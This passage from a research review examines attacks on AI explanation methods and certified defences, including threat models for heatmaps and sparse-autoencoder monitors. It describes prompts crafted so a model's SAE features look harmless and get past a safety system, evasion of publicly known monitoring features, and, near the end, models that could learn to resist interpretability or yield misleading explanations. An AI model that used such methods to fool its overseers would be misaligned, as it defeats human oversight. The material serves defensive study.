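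A more general method is randomized smoothing, which replaces one answer with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to individual pixels. The procedure makes 100 noisy copies of an image, runs the explainer on each, and records whether a given pixel ranks in the top $K$% of the map. If the result is the same in clearly more than three quarters of the copies, the procedure certifies the pixel as important or unimportant. Otherwise it abstains and colours the pixel grey.

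The vote is stable because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. With normally distributed noise of size $\sigma$, a verdict that holds with probability above $\tau$ still holds, after a shift of length $R$, with probability above

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays at or above one half, so the majority cannot change, as long as $R \le \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Anani and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which gives $R \approx 0.10$. Because the vote uses a sample of copies, the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence and not with certainty.

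A radius of 0.10 is small. It limits the square root of the sum of squared changes over all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by a single grey level out of 255 already amounts to

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52$$

or about 15 times the radius. No doctor would notice such a change, yet the certificate doesn't cover it.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explainers on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The other methods that trace the score back through the network, including the gradient map and integrated gradients, had close to none. All the explainers did better when applied to the network's last spatial layer, which gives a coarse map that the researchers then enlarged.

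Stable maps were again not always useful. On ResNet-18, the gradient map and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates at the last layer because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every noisy copy. When Anani and colleagues put four images of different classes in a grid, these maps were no better than chance at locating the right image. RISE and LRP gave the best combination of stability and accuracy.

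The certificate applies to the smoothed map with its three verdicts, not to the original heatmap. A hospital that certified the smoothed map but displayed the original heatmap would have no guarantee for what the doctor sees. Still, the method treats the explainer as a black box, so it works for explainers that do not use gradients. Noppel's 2026 thesis lists guarantees for such explainers as an open problem, but Anani and colleagues have already solved part of it for smoothed maps.

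Certificates can also cover changes to the training data. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) studies explanations that name the training examples behind a prediction. For each example, it computes an interval instead of a single influence score. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true score for every training distribution within a set distance of the actual one. With the ordinary geometric distance, it could not certify the order of any pair of examples, so it develops a different measure.

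### Certificates for lists of features

Ladner and Althoff have extended certification to language models. They examine sparse autoencoders, which copy the model's activations, and transcoders, which are similar networks that approximate one of the model's internal steps. Their method feeds a sentence and its paraphrases into the model, records the activations at one word in one layer, and finds the smallest box that contains them all. The certificate covers every point in the box.

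To certify a feature, the method calculates the lowest and highest score it can reach anywhere in the box. A feature is sure to stay among the top $k$ if fewer than $k$ others can reach its lowest score. Here is an invented example with $k = 2$:

| Feature | Range of scores in the box | Rivals that can reach its lowest score | Certified for the top two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung infection | 5 to 7 | 1 | Yes |
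| Uncertainty | 2 to 6 | 3 | No |
| Anatomy | 1 to 4 | 3 | No |
| Dates | 0 to 3 | 3 | No |

An overseer could rely on "lung infection" staying in the list, whatever the attacker knows, as long as the activations stay inside the box.

In practice, only two or three of the top 20 features for layer 6 of GPT-2 had a certificate, even after Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE to make it easier to verify. An attacker may not be able to remove the other 17 or 18. When Ladner and Althoff attacked GPT-2's original SAE, using boxes built from single-synonym paraphrases, about 11 of the top 20 features stayed in place on average across the layers. For any given SAE, the true worst case lies somewhere between what attacks achieve and what the certificate guarantees, and here the two are far apart.

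The box is the weakest assumption, and it can be both too large and too small. It may contain points that no sentence produces. In Ladner and Althoff's main example, a numerical search found a point inside the box where the features related to biology disappear from the list for a request about culturing a sample. The change is supposedly due to a minor synonym swap, but they do not show a sentence that produces that point. The box can also be too small because it comes from a sample of paraphrases. Li and colleagues' attacker could insert any token, including nonsense, and the resulting activations could fall outside a box built from synonyms.

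To prove that every allowed sentence stays inside the boxes, a verifier would have to follow the whole set of inputs through the model, layer by layer. Current verifiers cannot do this for a full language model because the sets become too large to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block at a time, but their box for layer 6 of GPT-2 would have to be about five times larger.

They also certify how closely the SAE copies the model's activations, since an SAE that always displayed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but useless. Retraining reduced the certified error by about 90% on the paraphrase boxes. On boxes with the same width in every direction, it lowered the median bound from 320 to 95 at a radius of 0.1 but raised it from 11 to 30 at 0.01. The language model is itself unstable, with GPT-2 predicting a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym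 paraphrases. Even with a more accurate SAE, then, some changes in the features may correctly reflect changes in the model.

The method quickly becomes less informative as paraphrases get larger. The biggest SAE that Ladner and Althoff verified has 131,072 features and belongs to Llama 3.2 1B, a small model by current standards. In the model's first layer, the verifier could not determine whether 5,336 features would be active for single-synonym boxes. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, that number rose to 131,037. The verifier could still bound the SAE's copying error, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from it about which concepts would remain on the list.

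## Which attacker is realistic when a human reads the explanation

Certificates hold no matter what the attacker knows, but most explanations have no certificate, so a hospital still has to decide which attackers to prepare for. What a real attacker probably knows depends on who has access to the model, the explainer and the heatmaps. Evidence about what real attackers know doesn't settle how much knowledge the hospital should give its testers, or vice versa.

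### What a tester should assume

Let $p(K)$ be the share of attackers who have knowledge $K$, and let $s^*(K)$ again be the success rate of the best possible attack with that knowledge. If every attacker uses the best attack available to them, the two questions lead to different numbers:

$$\underbrace{\sum_K p(K)\, s^*(K)}_{\text{expected success of real attackers}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_K\, s^*(K)}_{\text{worst case}}$$

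Suppose that 2% of the people who attack a hospital's heatmaps have the weights and the explainer and always succeed, while the other 98% know less and succeed 5% of the time. Real attackers then succeed in $0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.069$ of cases, or about 7%, whereas a tester with full knowledge would succeed in 100%. If someone publishes the weights and the explainer's settings, the real attackers' success rate could quickly rise to 100%.

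Cryptographers have long had a reason to prepare for the worst case. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Many people have to handle a cipher system, so the enemy will probably get hold of it eventually, and an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a stolen system.

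*Understanding AI from the Inside* comes close to the principle when it suggests that developers test their systems against adversaries who know the safeguards fully. It also advises researchers to withhold some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. The two recommendations are compatible because secrecy can make an attack harder, even if tests should not rely on it.

Applying the principle requires deciding what counts as the key. A model's weights are a poor choice because the vendor's engineers have them, perhaps along with auditors and cloud providers, and a hospital can't replace a classifier as quickly as an army changes a key. An attacker can also benefit from a surrogate that only approximates the model, whereas an approximate cipher key is useless. The random choice of an explainer is much more like a key. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs would therefore get the weights,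 the list of explainers and their settings, but not the random choice. The tester should also know what radiologists expect to see, since much of that is in textbooks.

Kerckhoffs's principle applies regardless of how many attackers have the weights, so it is not evidence that white-box attacks are common. It would also be a mistake to reject white-box tests because such attacks are rare.

### How many outsiders have the weights

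Abdukhamidov and colleagues call white-box attacks, which require access to the model's weights, "impractical in most circumstances". They consider black-box attacks more realistic because the attacker only has to query the model. They give no figures, but a survey of people who build AI systems supports their point about access to weights.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what access other people had to their systems. In 4.1% of cases, third parties could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which is enough access for a white-box attack on predictions. In 34.6% of cases, they could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. Another 25.1% of participants gave third parties no access to the data, the model, its inputs or its outputs.

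These percentages describe systems rather than attackers, and a few open models might attract most of the attacks. The survey also grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with third parties, so an outsider with a paid upload account might not appear in the 34.6%. The access patterns cover data, weights and outputs but not explanations.

Access to queries was mostly all or nothing. Of all participants, 36.5% allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% allowed any number, while 19.1% did not answer. Combining these answers with the query counts for the attacks on heatmaps gives a rough idea of where each attack would be possible:

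| Attack on heatmaps | Queries needed | Systems that allow that many |
|---|---|---|
| eXIAA with a pool of 50 images | 51 | 29% to 44% |
| Query-efficient attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues | About 200 on average | 24% to 29% |
| AttaXAI at its limit | 50,000 | 17% to 24% |

The ranges reflect the survey's broad categories. They also make eXIAA and AttaXAI look less demanding than they are, because both attacks need explanations as well as answers from the model.

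The premise that outsiders rarely have the weights is therefore well supported, but the attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues may still be unrealistic. Their attacker had a closely matched surrogate and used the target's explainer to prepare the images. Anyone can download such a surrogate for ImageNet photographs. An outsider who wants to fool a hospital's X-ray classifier may have no comparable collection of X-rays for training one, and may not know which explainer the hospital uses.

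### Whether a surrogate amounts to full access

Zhang and colleagues gave their ADV² attacker complete access to the model and the explainer and called this assumption "conservative and realistic". The word "conservative" is about what a tester should assume, and Kerckhoffs's principle supports it. The claim that the assumption is also realistic rests on three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

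- An attacker who can query a model can train a surrogate of it.
- Many explainers are derived from the model, so the attacker can derive a surrogate explainer from the surrogate model.
- Images that fool the surrogates will also fool the real model and explainer.

An attacker can train a surrogate by querying the target model, but this can take many queries. Grosse and colleagues compared 40 papers on copying models, of which 35 needed at least 100 queries and ten needed more than 100,000. Only about 29% of the surveyed systems clearly allowed 100 or more. However, almost half of the survey participants (48.1%) took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate without sending any queries.

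An attacker with a copy of the classifier can derive gradient maps and CAM from it, because these explainers need nothing beyond the model. RTS also needs a separate network, which the copy doesn't include. The attacker could train another RTS network, but it might not draw similar maps. The attacker also has to know which explainer to derive, since images prepared for one explainer often disturb the maps of another.

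The evidence that different models produce similar explanation maps is mixed. When Abdukhamidov and colleagues moved images from one network to another, the CAM maps stayed similar, but both networks had been trained on ImageNet. Similarity is harder to assume for gradient maps, because two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still have different gradients.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that an attacker with suitable data, enough queries and the name of the explainer can realistically prepare an attack without the real weights. On the grid, this is a grey-box attacker with a partly known model and a known explainer. Results for an attacker with complete access show the most that this grey-box attacker could achieve, which may be far more than they would in practice.

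### Changing the input and knowing the internals

Li and colleagues say that their attacks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reflect realistic threat models, because an adversary can change a text much more easily than a model's activations. That is true, but their method needs the weights of both the language model and the SAE to work out which words to change, so someone who can only type into a chatbot can't use it.

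Anyone can download the models (Gemma 2 and Llama 3) and SAEs used in the experiments, which ran on a single 80 GB graphics processor. An outsider with a modest budget could therefore be a white-box attacker, provided that the overseer uses the same SAE in the same way.

Besides the weights, the attacker needs to know how the overseer reads the features. Li and colleagues added the words "The previous sentence is about" after each text and read the features at the end of the prompt. An overseer might add nothing and read the features at every word, or might use an SAE for another layer. Attacks aimed at other layers also worked, but that doesn't show that a text prepared for one layer would mislead an overseer who reads another. An outsider would have to learn these details or prepare for several possibilities.

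Li and colleagues also describe two adversaries. Their main example is a user who tries to get past a safety system by writing a prompt that makes the SAE's features look harmless. In that case the provider and the reader may be on the same side. The other adversary is a provider whose interests conflict with the reader's, which is the case Bordt and colleagues examined. The provider has the model's weights even if the model is secret, while the user has them only if it is public.

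### Who sees the explanation

At many hospitals, only staff would see the heatmap. An outsider who submits an altered X-ray would learn the diagnosis at most, so attacks that need the heatmap after each query, such as AttaXAI, would not work. The outsider could still prepare an image on a surrogate model, but wouldn't see the resulting heatmap and could learn from failed attempts only if the hospital reacted visibly.

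In *Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025), the overseer is a security analyst who has to decide whether to take down a website that a model has flagged as malicious. If the site's owner can distort the explanation, the analyst may dismiss a correct warning. The owner has a clear motive but would not normally see the analyst's screen. Mia and Pritom examine six attacks and list two as open to anyone, but both of these require a target explanation. An owner who has never seen one of the analyst's explanations would have to guess what the explanation for a harmless site looks like.

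The situation is different when the person affected by the decision also receives the explanation. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the result. In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) note that explanations can help an adversary design more effective attacks, for instance by revealing which features matter most. An applicant who applies again with altered details gets another explanation and can compare the two.

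But most applicants can't do this 50,000 times. Someone who applies for a mortgage five times gets five explanations and may attract attention. An online service that returns an instant quote with reasons is far more exposed, because a script can submit thousands of made-up applications.

Giving the explanation to applicants also makes them potential victims. Vadillo and colleagues describe a case in which the model correctly rejects a loan but gives the wrong reason, so the applicant tries to fix something irrelevant. The most likely attacker here is the bank, which already has the explanation and may have the weights. If a loan officer also reads the explanation, the applicant may be a second attacker who wants to mislead the officer.

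A hospital that keeps its heatmaps private should also check where else the vendor sells the product. An attacker who can subscribe to the same service can upload X-rays to their own account and study the heatmaps. If that account uses the same weights and explainer settings as the hospital's, the attacker gets nearly all the feedback that the hospital withholds.

### What the overseer can check

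An overseer might look at the input, the model's output, the explanation or all three. Vadillo and colleagues start from the usual definition of an attack on a prediction, in which people check only that the altered input looks normal and don't compare it with the model's answer. This definition doesn't fit a doctor well, because a doctor sees the diagnosis next to the X-ray.

Let $f(x)$ be the model's diagnosis, $h(x)$ the doctor's own diagnosis and $y$ the truth. An ordinary attack produces $f(x) \ne h(x) = y$. If the doctor has time to notice the disagreement and the authority to overrule the model, the attack may achieve nothing. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead look for cases where the doctor is wrong and the model is right, and then change the model's answer so that

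$$f(x) = h(x) \ne y$$

In a *human error confirmation* attack, the model's output matches the doctor's mistake, so the doctor has no reason to look again. To choose such a case, the attacker has to know where this doctor tends to make mistakes, and can't learn that from the model's weights.

Adding an explanation gives the doctor something else to check, but it also gives the attacker a way to persuade. After a dual attack, the doctor may trust a false diagnosis more than they would without a heatmap. Vadillo and colleagues consider a heatmap that fits neither the true diagnosis nor the false one much harder to get past a reader. How good the heatmap has to be depends on the reader's expertise. The hospital examples in this table are illustrations of their categories:

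| Overseer's expertise | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | A patient who reads their own heatmap | Almost any explanation will do |
| Medium | A junior doctor who can see cloudy patches but is unsure what they mean | An explanation that fits the visible features or the predicted diagnosis |
| Partial | A bone specialist who reads a chest X-ray | An explanation that is right about the parts this person knows |
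| High | A chest radiologist | An ambiguous case in which two explanations are reasonable |

To mislead the radiologist, the attacker might choose a film that shows two abnormalities and make the heatmap highlight the less important one. When nobody can step in before a decision takes effect, as in a self-driving car, the attacker can ignore the explanation and attack only the output.

Vadillo and colleagues developed this framework by reasoning about the possible cases and did not test it on people. They also define an expert as someone who recognises a wrong output or explanation, which real experts don't always do. The study of lung scans showed that radiologists can disagree widely about what a heatmap has marked, so some specialists may be no harder to mislead than the junior doctor in the table.

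### Five possible adversaries

Mia and Pritom match each attacker's role to a level of knowledge about the model. A developer has white-box access, an auditor has grey-box or black-box access, and an ordinary user typically has black-box access. This is a reasonable starting point, but it omits what each person knows about the explainer and doesn't account for public models. The next table adds both, using the grid's terms.

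| Adversary | Model | Explainer | Sees the explanation? | Likely setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider facing a hosted model | Hidden, or partly known if the vendor started from a public model | Hidden, or partly known because few explainers are in common use | Only if the service returns it | Black-box or grey-box |
| Outsider facing an open-weight model with public SAEs | Known, because anyone can download it | Known if the overseer uses a public SAE, partly known if the overseer trained a new one | Can compute it if the SAE is public | White-box or grey-box |
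| Data supplier | Partly known, because the supplier has training data but not the final weights | Hidden or partly known, unless the buyer publishes it | Usually not | Grey-box |
| Vendor under audit | Known, because the vendor built it | Known if the regulator announces it in advance, otherwise partly known | Can compute it for any explainer it suspects | White-box or grey-box |
| Insider at the hospital | Hidden to most clinical staff, known to an engineer who maintains the system | Usually known by name, less often in detail | Yes | Mostly grey-box |

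The outsider attacking an open-weight model can be the best informed of the five. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if developers monitor a model with publicly known SAE features, attackers may write inputs that don't activate them. A developer can avoid the simplest version of this problem by training a private SAE, whose features may differ substantially from the public ones. But the attacker still has the language model and can test an input on several public SAEs before using it.

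The insider may know little about the software but a lot about the people who use it. A radiographer, for example, knows what normal heatmaps look like and which doctors check them carefully. A radiographer may also have easier options than an adversarial attack. If they can replace an X-ray before it reaches the classifier, they might use another patient's film, which would produce a genuine diagnosis of pneumonia and a genuine heatmap. Swapping two files takes almost no effort, and Grosse and colleagues argue that attackers weigh effort against benefits.

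In a loose sense, "grey-box" describes most outsiders, because few people who attack a system know nothing about it. They know what the model is for, they may guess which public model it came from, and they can name the most common explainers. But the term is not very informative if these facts are enough to qualify, because it then covers almost everyone.

Under the grid's stricter definitions, outsiders are spread more widely across the attacker types. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 7.7% of the models were publicly available, and anyone who also identifies the explainer of such a model is a white-box attacker. Another 7.4% of the participants let third parties submit inputs but gave them no access to the outputs, the model or the training data. Those outsiders have less access than a black-box attacker, who sees the outputs. The 48.1% of participants who adapted third-party models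 are the best evidence for the grey-box claim, although the survey doesn't show how many of those models an attacker could identify.

"Grey-box" is therefore a fair first guess for an outsider attacking a hosted model, but it can seriously underestimate the attacker when the model has open weights and public SAEs. In either case, the hospital needs to know what the outsider doesn't know.

### When the AI system is the adversary

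A model might itself be the source of a misleading explanation. Such a model isn't necessarily a white-box attacker, even though it contains all its own weights. A language model has no automatic way to read its parameters, just as people can't list the connections between their own neurons. It also has no automatic way to find out which explainer an overseer uses.

A model can also produce misleading explanations without any information about the explainer. Suppose a developer rewards an X-ray classifier during training whenever its heatmap falls on the lungs. Training then favours any weights that produce such heatmaps, even if they still base the diagnosis on pen marks, so the explanations may mislead without the developer intending it. The grid's nine cells don't cover this case, because the result depends on whether the explanations influenced training, not on what information the model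 has.

The evidence is limited, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the possibility that sufficiently capable models will learn to resist analysis if interpretability methods are deployed or published. A developer can reduce the risk of accidentally training a model against an explainer by keeping at least one explainer out of training and using it only for checks.

### What real attackers do

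In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write that abundant real-world evidence suggests attackers use simple tactics against systems that use machine learning. They say security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks.

Later papers repeat the point. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues failed to identify anyone who computes gradients for real attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the claim to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. It argues that outsiders can't access such a model's gradients, that these systems aren't built for outsiders to query, and that the most practical attack is to make simple changes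 without any knowledge of the model. Both papers cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim about real attackers, so neither independently confirms it.

An attacker with complete access to a model, including its weights, may never compute gradients because a crude trick works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) instead considers an attacker who can't compute gradients but follows much the same strategy as one who can, by trying random changes and keeping the best. If real attackers do this, a test that uses gradients can still find weaknesses they might exploit, though they would probably need more attempts.

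Investigators may also find simple tactics more often because those tactics are easier to recognise. An altered image doesn't come with a record of how someone made it. Evidence from 2022 can't show what attackers do now, particularly if the tools they need have become cheaper.

All of this evidence concerns attacks on models' predictions or training data. Grosse and colleagues refer to earlier reports of attackers altering inputs or poisoning training data in practice. None of the evidence documents an attack on an explanation outside research, though one could have happened without being noticed. A successful attack would leave the overseer satisfied, and a hospital that later discovered a false diagnosis might record a medical error without asking whether someone had tampered with the heatmap.

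If real attackers do prefer simple tactics, a search for real cases should probably start with tactics simpler than gradient-based attacks on heatmaps. For example, a bank could rerun LIME until gender disappears from the list, without using gradients or altering inputs. An ordinary incident report probably wouldn't mention this, but a regulator could look for it by requiring the bank to keep every explanation it generates for a decision, including those it never sends.
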